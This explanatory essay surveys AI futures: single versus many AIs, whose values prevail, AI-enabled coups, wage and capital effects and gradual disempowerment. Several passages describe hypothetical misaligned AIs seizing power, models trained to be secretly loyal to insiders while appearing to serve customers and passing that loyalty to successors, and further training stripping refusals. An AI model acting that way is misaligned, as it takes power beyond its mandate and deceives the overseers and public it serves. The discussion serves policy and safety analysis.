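Since 2026 the contrast has also gone by "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". In the monotheistic picture, a single AI ends up controlling everything. Its values decide the future, so developers have to align it correctly on the first attempt. They also have a strong reason to race, because the second team to finish may never get to use its AI, however well aligned it is. Even people's wealth would depend on what the single AI lets them keep.

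In the polytheistic picture, many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate for a long time. Developers can learn from a badly aligned AI and do better with the next one. A company that falls a few months behind loses some customers, but not its chance to influence the long-run future. A single dangerous AI is less of a threat if most of the others are aligned and defence is not much harder than attack. But the aligned AIs may gradually change through competition or contact with the rest, so the outcome can be bad even if most AIs start out aligned. People also risk losing influence through competition even if nobody attacks them.

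This contrast supports the polarity axis better than any claim that one side is good and the other bad. The number of powers affects which problems people have to solve. With one power, almost everything depends on its values and on whether anyone can correct them. With several powers, the future also depends on how they compete, what they can agree on and whether good values can survive.

It also complicates the leverage test, because a measure that prevents one bad outcome can make another more likely. Stronger computer security and closer races make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over the world, but they make it equally hard for an aligned AI to stop dangerous rivals. People who favour such measures are therefore partly betting that a world with many AIs is safer than one with a single AI.

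## Does it matter more whose values prevail?

The comparison between a lottery and a portfolio assumed a 10% chance that a new AGI shares humanity's values. If the value of a future is proportional to the share of it that aligned AGIs control, doubling that chance doubles the expected value, whether there is one power or a thousand. Bostrom also concedes that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, so knowing that there is only one power doesn't tell us how good the future will be. The obvious rival to polarity is an axis that sorts futures by whose values prevail, meaning whose aims decide how people live and what happens to the world's resources.

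### Three questions in one

The question of whose values will prevail may mean any of three things. Many writers on AI risk ask whether the winning values will be human or an AI's. Their stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which stands for any goal that people would find worthless. Others ask whether one ruler, one nation or everybody will get their way. The third question is whether the values will be fixed or still open to argument. This matters because if a slave-owning government in 1800 had built its moral opinions into machines that enforced them for ever, slavery might still be legal.

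| Future | Leading powers | Whose values | Open to revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator's AIs obey him and enforce his views after his death | One | One person's | No |
| An elected world government | One | Most voters' | Yes |
| Two rival states, each with a fixed official doctrine | Two | Two ruling parties' | No |
| A dozen democracies | Twelve | Many nations' | Yes |
| An AI that wants only paperclips rules alone | One | An AI's | No |

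Sorting futures by whether human or AI values prevail separates the paperclip machine from the other four. Sorting them by openness groups it with the dictator and the two rival states. An author who puts "values" first therefore has to say which of these distinctions they mean.

### What humanity would want

"Humanity's values" is hard to define, since people disagree. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) began *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by distinguishing what people ask for from what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not get him what he wants, which Yudkowsky calls his volition.

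Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out this deeper wish for everyone, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed together for longer. It would then act where these wishes agree. A strong, clear preference in 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one in 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's far wiser future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

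Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favored something better. He opposed building a short list of moral principles into an AI, because there would be no way to undo a bad choice by the programmers. He also thought programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But they would still choose the first definition of volition, and he admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different results. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to fail visibly and safely. That would leave whoever acted next to decide whose values prevail.

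A superintelligence that carried out this plan might well be a singleton, though it would serve everybody's values. Sorting scenarios by polarity would group it with the dictator, while sorting them by whose values prevail would separate the two, provided that people's wishes agree enough to guide it.

### How far short could a surviving future fall?

The fullest recent case for attending to values is *Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. *Better Futures* treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, S × F. Surviving, S, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or takeover by an AI that does not pursue what people want. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen, as a fraction of the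 best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

In MacAskill's illustration, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best one. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S). It is 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and 1 if both are 80%.

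The ratio compares the sizes of two problems, neither of which is likely to be solved completely. MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving flourishing the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that survival and flourishing deserve roughly similar priority. His model also divides the values question, counting a takeover by an AI with worthless goals as a failure to survive and choices between human values as affecting flourishing.

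The result depends on F being low. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend that assumption in *No Easy Eutopia*. On their scale, a future worth 10% is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything harmless, war has ended and animals suffer very little.

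Even this world could lose most of its potential value through a mistake that its inhabitants never notice. They might treat digital minds as property or misunderstand what makes a life good. If only conscious experience matters, the resources used for lives full of friendship and achievement might have supported far more bliss. But a galaxy of blissful machines may be almost worthless if friendship and achievement matter in themselves.

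A toy model shows how single mistakes could do so much damage. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best one in a thousand score at least 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that. But the factors may not be independent, because a society wise enough to get one thing right may get others right too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average score would rise to 0.17, and about 13% of futures would reach half of the top score.

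Much also depends on how a moral view treats scale. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other views cap value at a level that a single solar system could nearly reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these views are demanding in a different way. If a view caps good and bad things separately, a civilisation spread over every reachable galaxy would lose more than half its possible value by devoting just one star system's worth of resources to something terrible.

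Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this problem. But then adding one happy solar system to a universe with a million galaxies of joy and a million of misery would take it from worthless to nearly ideal.

A believer in proportional value should also prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical. Someone who mainly wants people to survive and live well would refuse the gamble and might put F at 80% or more. For that person, improving flourishing matters no more than improving survival, so the case for this version of the values axis depends partly on how much distant galaxies count.

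### Would people come to agree?

A narrow target is easier to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers whether societies might likewise aim at the best future. The most hopeful possibility is that nearly everyone with power would eventually discover the correct moral view and want to act on it. In that case even a world dictator might bring about a wonderful future, and neither the number of powers nor which of them won would matter much. A surprising number of readers of the essay's drafts held this view.

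People's agreement that health and wealth are good is weak evidence that they share the same values, because health and wealth help with almost any goal. Two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people who agree on curing diseases may disagree completely about what to do once no diseases remain.

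Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people may not want advice that challenges their basic commitments. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook. Greater wealth may not help much either, although one might expect people to spend more on others once they can satisfy every selfish wish. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

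Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that agreement is unlikely whichever theory of morality is correct. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may seem alien to most people, who might not want to follow it even if they learned it. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same view. Even two committed utilitarians could still disagree about exactly which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

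This argument weakens the division between human and AI values. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three possibilities: almost nobody converges; humans converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens; or humans, AIs and aliens often converge. They think the second view, though common, is less plausible than the other two. Shared human nature is too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target, and anything strong enough to do so, such as a decisive moral argument, might also persuade other minds. In a footnote to the series, they allow that AI systems with the right moral view could run a near-best society.

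However, their argument concerns the best possible use of the universe. On simpler matters, such as whether to kill everyone for raw materials, humans agree with one another far more than they would with a paperclip-maximizing AI. The distinction between human and AI values is therefore a reasonable way to sort futures by whether people survive, but a poor way to sort the futures in which they do.

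### The danger of imposing values

A person who believes that only their own values lead to a good future has a reason to seek control over everyone else. Carlsmith examines this reasoning in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, an essay series he summarised in a lecture at Stanford in October 2024. If nature is indifferent and greater intelligence does not make agents kinder, then anyone who wants a good world apparently has to steer it. Yudkowsky and others expect a powerful AI to seek control for this reason. Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning applies between people. If you and your best friend each became superintelligent and remade the universe to suit your own values, each of you might find the other's universe as worthless as one full of paperclips. He leaves open whether human values differ that much, but he has not seen an argument that they would converge.

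Carlsmith thinks this desire for control could go badly wrong in two ways. It can lead people to break the rules that let them live together. The imaginary paperclip machine kills, steals and overthrows governments for reasons that have little to do with paperclips, and a powerful utilitarian who thought human bodies were an inefficient use of matter would have the same reasons. Control over the future's values can also become tyranny over the people who live in it, if it works by brainwashing them rather than persuading them.

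He answers by drawing on the norms people have developed for living with those who disagree. If your neighbour spends every weekend on a pointless hobby in their backyard, you have no right to step in and improve their life, though you may intervene if they are torturing someone. But he does not think people should dismiss the risk of hostile AI just because it might be used to justify bad behaviour. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, an activist who treated grizzly bears with great gentleness and was eaten by one.

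Carlsmith's point matters for scenario schemes because the same values can prevail through open debate or through conquest. A scheme that records only whose values prevail would put both futures in the same category.

Forethought uses a rough calculation to argue that seizing power is rarely the best way to promote good values. Suppose somebody has one billionth of the world's power and multiplies it by a hundred. If nobody else's values would ever converge with theirs, this gains them about one millionth of what total power would be worth. If values do converge widely, and F is 10%, they could gain as much by raising the probability of survival by one in 100,000. Forethought thinks a lifetime of ordinary work on the problem could raise it by more than that. But it makes an exception for people who could increase their power enormously, who may include the heads of governments and leading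 AI companies.

### Trading instead of fighting

People with different values could bargain instead. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that rivals for power may both expect to gain from this, much as two AIs can gain by merging instead of going to war. Philosophers call such bargains moral trade when people make them for moral reasons. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob might start recycling and Annie stop littering in return, and both would think the world had improved.

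The gains from compromise could be much larger after AGI. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia near home, while a small group wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other galaxies, leaving both with nearly everything they wanted. Two groups can also share the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other only wisdom, splitting the resources equally gives each half of what it wants. If they instead use all the resources together to create beings who are 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each gets 90% of what it wants.

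Trade works less well if both sides want every galaxy for incompatible purposes. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god may gain less from bargaining with each other than either would from bargaining with an environmentalist.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. MacAskill's draft estimate is that suffering deserves roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. On that estimate, if 10% of all resources went to carrying out such threats and the other 90% were used perfectly, the future would be worth between 50% of the best possible future and slightly less than nothing.

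The prospects for trade affect MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, given survival. In an earlier book he put it at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he settled on 5–10% after studying them in more depth.

The number of powers matters again here, because moral trade needs at least two parties. Forethought lists concentrated power among the obstacles to a good future, since a small group of rulers is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. The same arithmetic applies to a handful of AGIs, which may all be unaligned. If one person in a thousand holds the correct view, there is only a 63% chance that even a thousand randomly chosen rulers would include one of them, and real contests for power may favour the ruthless.

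The relevant number here is how many people share power, which can differ greatly from the number of great powers. An elected world government that protects minorities could allow millions of moral trades, while a world of four dictatorships might have only four traders. Democracy alone is not enough, because a majority can ban things that only a minority values.

Trade also needs some way to prevent threats. Superintelligence might make contracts impossible to break, but Forethought doubts that a legal system able to stop threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Preventing threats everywhere is the kind of coordination problem that Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve. Moral trade may therefore work best with many holders of power and a single enforcer above them.

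### Putting values through the same tests

In a written scenario, the author can state whose wishes the AIs carry out, so readers may agree more easily about this than about the number of powers. In the real world, values are harder to observe than chips or battleships, because a ruler can lie about his aims and nobody knows exactly what they would want after a thousand years of reflection. "Prevail" also suggests one winner. If ten groups divide the galaxies between them, the question becomes how many values share the future, which raises the same counting problem as polarity.

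The axis is much less reliable if it sorts futures by whether the winning values are good. That builds a verdict into the axis, as the labels "tyranny" and "balance" would for polarity. MacAskill points out that his argument does not require objective moral truths, since a reader who rejects them can replace "the correct view" with whatever they would want after ideal reflection. But two readers who do this may have different ideals, and they will then sort the same future differently even though each is consistent.

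The values axis does better than polarity on resemblance because it separates a world republic from a world dictatorship. But this advantage comes partly from how the axis is defined. If values "prevail" only when they determine what happens, futures with similar prevailing values are bound to be similar. "Human values" is also a broad category, which groups a future ruled by a dictator with obedient AIs with a future of a dozen democracies.

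Bostrom allowed that shared values could create a singleton, but power also changes values. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy as a defining practice. After intense pressure from the US federal government, its president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. Many countries abolished the slave trade under pressure from Britain, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after their defeat in 1945. In each case the stronger party's values spread, but where competition rewards growth above all else, even the strongest party may not keep the values it started with.

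The answer's durability depends on which of the three questions the scheme asks. The answer to "Whose values?" can change with each election or generation, unless someone locks it in. "Are the ruling values open to revision?" is probably the most useful question, because its answer is more stable and readers can give it without judging whether the values are good. Openness to revision also resembles MacAskill's own goal, viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards the best futures without knowing in advance what they are. He suggests that in such a state extinction and similar catastrophes would be very unlikely, many moral outlooks could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection.

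People can act on the values axis, but often only indirectly. MacAskill lists several promising ways to improve flourishing. One is to give advanced AI good, reflective values, rather than only making it accept correction from its owners. Others are to make better decisions about space and the rights of digital minds, and to prevent a few humans from concentrating power. The last would change who holds power without changing anyone's values.

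## Who controls a dominant power, and who shares its gains?

A count of powers treats each power as a single actor, so it doesn't show who gives the orders inside a power or who receives the income it produces. These may be different people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of any meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, and notes that people might suffer it while staying alive and prosperous. People could also keep their votes but become poor, if most income went to owners whom no government could tax.

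### How a few people could seize control

Dictators depend on other people's cooperation. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will follow him, and a president who ignores the constitution needs police, officials and engineers who keep coming to work. Any of them may refuse, leak the plan or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing all of these people's jobs, and describes three ways a small group might use such AI.

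A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that were loyal to him personally and followed even his illegal orders. Nobody would then be in a position to refuse such an order. Because he would already hold office lawfully, the change might look like modernisation until he cancelled an election.

People at an AI company might also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve its customers. If the army and the ministries then adopted the model, the plotters would have agents throughout the state. AI systems increasingly help develop their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without later developers noticing.

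Exclusive access to advanced AI might be enough for a small group to take control, even if every AI were open about whom it served. If the leaders of one company or agency had the only systems better than any human at planning cyberattacks, designing weapons and working out political strategy, they could run vast numbers of copies against opponents who had nothing comparable.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AIs that refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders check the AIs for hidden loyalties. They also want military AIs to follow the law, and several bodies to share access to the strongest systems.

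The number of powers affects some of these dangers more than others. A group is less likely to have exclusive access if rival developers are only a few months behind. But hidden loyalties don't depend on a lead, and a government in a close race has a reason to keep its best systems secret, which leaves fewer people able to notice a plot. A coup may not change the number of powers. If one of two rival superpowers became a dictatorship, the world would still be bipolar.

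A human coup might also end with no human in charge. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* thought that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves, because that person would have to trust AIs with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep them in check. The reader also remarked that a successful coup would at least suggest that alignment works, since the AIs would have seized a country and then handed control to the person who asked them to.

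### Whose orders an aligned AI follows

People who want to seize power with AI need it to reliably do what some person wants, which is also what alignment researchers are trying to build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the resulting problem as the AGI alignment dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*. By AGI they mean a system much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, and they assume it could dominate humanity. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it may take power for itself, since power helps with almost any goal. If its goals are the intended ones, the designers hold that power instead and may use it to subjugate everyone else.

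The two dangers trade off against each other. Let p be the probability that an AGI is aligned with the people who give it orders, t the chance of a catastrophe if it isn't, and m the chance that those people cause one if it is. The total risk is then (1 − p)t + pm.

Suppose t is 80% and m is 30%. Raising p from 50% to 90% cuts the total risk from 55% to 35%, so alignment is still well worth having. But who is in control matters more as alignment improves. When p is 90%, 27 of the 35 percentage points come from the people giving the orders, and cutting m to 10% would lower the total to 17%.

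If m were larger than t, better alignment would make the world more dangerous. Some philosophers think t is lower than people fear. They argue that moderate power might serve an AI's goals just as well as extreme power, or that an AI might act on a jumble of learned habits rather than pursue any goal single-mindedly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, and that extreme power would help with many of those. They add that an AI guided by habits could still have learned the habit of gathering power.

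They don't think the dilemma is inescapable, however. Misuse harms people whose interests the AI does not take into account, so an AGI aligned with the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out.

Present techniques can't guarantee such broad alignment. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers until it is helpful and refuses harmful requests. But a little further training can remove the refusals, so anyone who controls the model can give it new goals. That could be a government that coerces the developers or a thief who steals the weights. Designing an AI to accept correction has the same drawback, because whoever can correct its mistakes can also direct it to commit a crime.

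An AI might instead be aligned with a ruler's goals as they stood on a single date. If he later changed his mind, it would no longer serve his goals, so he would find it harder to use it for long schemes. But he and everyone else would then be living with a powerful AI that nobody directs. Similarly, an AGI that resists misuse could protect people from its owner, but the owner might be unable to overrule it if its judgement were poor.

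Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in measures that reduce both dangers, such as slowing down races, having independent experts assess AI systems before release, and making developers liable for harm. Publishing a powerful model's weights is a harder case because it stops a few owners from monopolising AI but lets many more people misuse it.

### A world of many autocrats

Spreading aligned AGI among more rulers doesn't automatically make the world safer. Suppose each ruler with an aligned AGI is 10% likely to try to subjugate everyone else, and a ruler without rivals always succeeds. With one ruler, the risk is 10%. With ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one tries, and one attempt on average. The ten-ruler world is therefore safer only if the other nine can defeat about nine attempts out of ten. That may be realistic if defence is easier than attack, but it is demanding otherwise.

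A stable balance among the ten wouldn't free their subjects either. Ten dictators with AI armies might be unable to conquer one another while each ruled his people without their consent. This world would be multipolar, but it might lack the outside correction that Bostrom described. If all ten states are dictatorships, people may have no better state to move to, and AI border guards could stop them from leaving anyway.

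### What happens to wages

People could lose their incomes without anyone seizing power. Most people live mainly on wages, which depend on how much employers need human work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what might happen to wages as machines learn to do more of that work.

They break work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines or people can do the tasks below a moving frontier, and only people can do those above it. The economy needs all the tasks, so those only people can do pay high wages, provided there are enough machines to do the rest.

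Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Meanwhile, people save and build more machines, which makes the remaining human work scarcer and more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. The values they use in their simulations imply the following results for an economy that never quite runs out of human tasks:

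| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| Over 18% | None: wages fall to what a machine would earn for the same work |

The top row is their "business as usual" scenario, which resembles the past century in rich countries. Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9% a year. Beyond that, saving can't keep up with automation, and above 18% human work is no longer scarce at all.

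If human tasks do run out, wages collapse however much people save. In one scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly but collapse before then, while economic growth settles at 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the remaining scenario, a burst of automation takes over most tasks but leaves many that are much harder to automate. Wages fall early and start rising again in about the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

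Other assumptions change the outlook for wages. If the economy depends on fixed supplies of minerals or land, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if some tasks always need people. If AI also speeds up research, productivity may rise so fast that workers gain even after wages have fallen to that level. A society might also reserve some work for people, such as judging court cases, which would keep labour scarce.

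In this model, one household does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, the household lives on the income from its machines and is richer than before. In a real economy, many workers own few machines or none, so how they would fare depends on who owns the rest.

### Who owns the machines

The blogger Rudolf L argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that people with money will be able to buy AI talent, while everyone else will lose the chance to rise through their own work. Society could then become static, with those who were rich before AGI staying on top.

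*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by revisiting the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless taxes, wars or other shocks interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers to use it. As the rich accumulated more hammers per worker, each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. Once robots can swing the hammers, this correction disappears, and capital's share of income, historically 20–40% in rich countries, could rise towards 100%.

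Capital ownership is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75.

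Trammell and Patel expect the Gini coefficient for income to rise to perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. One reason for the rise is that poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an economy run by robots. Another is that the fastest-growing companies tend to be private ones that small investors can't buy into. The gap could keep widening after that, because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns on their savings.

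Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, largely by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If production no longer needed workers, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Selling natural resources would help only a little, since they account for about 5% of world income.

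In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) suggest that the gains from AI may be shared unequally within countries as well as between them. They expect AI systems to decide who gets credit, insurance and contracts, and to favour people whose work leaves digital records. A street trader without such records could be shut out long before a robot could do her job, while wealthy people in the same city remained well connected. A country could therefore rank among the leading powers while many of its people gained almost nothing.

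Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay need separate scrutiny. The first is that labour's share of income will go to zero, and the second is that a global progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He found the argument hard to follow because it combines many issues, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that may be false.

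Labour's share might not go to zero if people insist on human carers, musicians or judges. As machine-made goods became cheap, people would spend more of their income on those services. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could even rise if AI left some important work to people, but they doubt it will. One of their readers objects that AIs might end up owning most of the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets that AIs would understand better than human investors could. Then even the heirs of today's rich would lose out.

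### A hundredfold economy

Very rapid growth doesn't guarantee that most people will be better off. The world produces about $100 trillion a year and has about eight billion people, or $12,500 each. If AGI multiplied output a hundredfold, to $10,000 trillion, and 1% of people received 99% of it, the other 7.92 billion would share $100 trillion, or about $12,600 each, roughly today's average. The 80 million people at the top would receive about $124 million each, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.98.

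Many people alive today would still gain, because most have less than the average income now. Their $12,600 might also buy more if robots made food and medicine cheaply, although the rich could outbid them for things robots can't make more of, such as beautiful beaches.

Each extra 1% of output shared equally would give everyone another $12,500, so a 4% tax would give everyone $50,000 a year. In a world that rich, whether anyone could make the owners share is a bigger question than whether they could afford to.

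### Proposals for sharing the gains

Trammell and Patel favour taxing capital heavily and progressively, and large inheritances above all. But capital can move. They imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade if the interest rate is 5%, but within a year if it is 100%. Robot factories also don't need skilled workers nearby, so owners could move them almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space.

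A tax on capital may also slow growth, because it discourages saving. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, the growth rate is half the saving rate, minus 10 percentage points. A country that saves 56% of its output grows by 18% a year. If a tax cut saving to 46%, growth would fall to 13%. Of two countries that started out equal, the one without the tax would be twice as large in about 15 years and ten times as large in about 50. A country that taxed capital to share its gains could therefore lose its place among the leading powers. A dictatorship that could force its people to save might grow faster for the same reason. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with Trammell, discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

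AI companies could instead promise to share their gains before they have any, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would agree to give away a large part of any profits so enormous that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The promise costs little when it is made because the company will probably never earn such profits. In the hundredfold economy, a company whose profits were 10% of world output could give away half of them and provide $62,500 a year for everyone on Earth.

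The promise is hard to enforce once it becomes expensive. A company with a tenth of world output might be able to ignore a court, or it could reinvest its earnings so that they never counted as profits. The company or its trustees would also decide who benefits, unless the clause gave that decision to someone else.

In 2025, Bostrom suggested a different approach, which he called open global investment. Companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home government, and people anywhere in the world could buy shares in them. He thought this would not be ideal, but would be fairer than a secret national project, which would offer foreigners nothing. Foreigners who owned part of the leading developer might also have less reason to race against it. Trammell and Patel describe the proposal as merging the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded giants, or even one, which governments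 would regulate like utilities.

The proposal would open the best investments to ordinary savers, but it wouldn't help people who have no savings. Even in the United States, most people own few or no shares, and a poor farmer elsewhere would be in a worse position. Governments could address this by giving every person some shares at the start. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest paying every newborn from taxes on large inheritances. Foreign shareholders would still depend on the company's home government, which could raise taxes on the company or seize it.

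### One axis or two?

Control and distribution pass Wright and Cairns's check for independent factors, since all four of these worlds seem possible:

| | Most people share the gains | A few people take the gains |
|---|---|---|
| **People can remove their rulers** | An elected government owns much of the capital and pays everyone a dividend | Voters want to tax capital, but its owners keep moving it abroad |
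| **People cannot remove their rulers** | A dictator pays everyone a generous allowance | A ruling family keeps the machines and the income |

Peter Frase's book *Four Futures*, by contrast, asks whether a society is equal or hierarchical, which combines the two questions.

The two questions become more connected over time. A dictator who pays people an allowance can cut it whenever he likes if they can't remove him. In the other mixed case, the owners of most of the capital could spend some of it on politics until the voters' power was only formal. Trammell and Patel note that if only incomes mattered, the state could own everything and send out equal payments. They want to spread ownership itself because they think this would also spread power, though it is uncertain whether owning capital would preserve anyone's influence.

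They also think that voters could keep control of the state after their work lost its value. In their view, people have power if they are necessary for production or if they can cause enough destruction, and AI may put the latter within more people's reach. One of their readers was unconvinced, arguing that a biological weapon endangers people much more than a state that runs on machines, and that if such threats did work, rulers would have a reason to keep the population small and under guard.

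If a scheme has room for only one of the two, control is therefore probably the better choice. People who control their government can change how it shares income, but people who only receive an income may be unable to protect it. A scheme with room for both should treat them separately, because a comfortable population under a dictator and a poor population in a democracy need different remedies.

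A coup against a world government would put everyone under the same rulers, while victims of a coup in one of ten equal powers could flee to the other nine, if those were free and would accept them. How often coups happen may depend more on how each power guards its AI systems than on the number of powers.

The distribution of gains depends on the number of separate tax authorities, which may have little to do with the number of great powers. A singleton could tax capital wherever its owners moved it, if whoever controlled the singleton wanted to. A merely unipolar world might have nearly 200 governments competing for investment, and its leading power might tolerate tax havens or be one itself. Five great powers that bound themselves and their allies to the same tax could collect more than a single power that tolerated havens.

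## Can people lose influence in a world of many aligned powers?

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. There need not be a clear ruler, as there is after a coup, or two clear sides, as there are in a dispute over taxing capital. This could happen even if every AI obeys its owner.

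If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose influence over a world of several powers even if each power's AIs do what their owners want. This matters for polarity because such a world, with no singleton and no rogue AI, can look like the safe outcome.

### How institutions could stop needing people

The argument starts from why governments and markets serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also need human workers, soldiers and officials to function, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

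In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of what it produces. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer earns wages too. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, with them, most of their say over what the economy makes.

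Companies would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. A firm whose staff check every AI decision will be slower than a rival whose staff do not. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security for human workers, few of which apply to AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation also have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer candidates and a further reason to automate.

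At first, people might grow richer while making a smaller share of economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people could not afford necessities even in a booming economy.

Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and those that badly damaged their followers tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others. This limited the harm a bad idea could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful idea in circulation whatever happened to the people who held it. They could also produce and test new variants faster than people learn to resist them.

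A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

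States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed governments towards more responsive institutions. A state that wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education also helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after about two generations.

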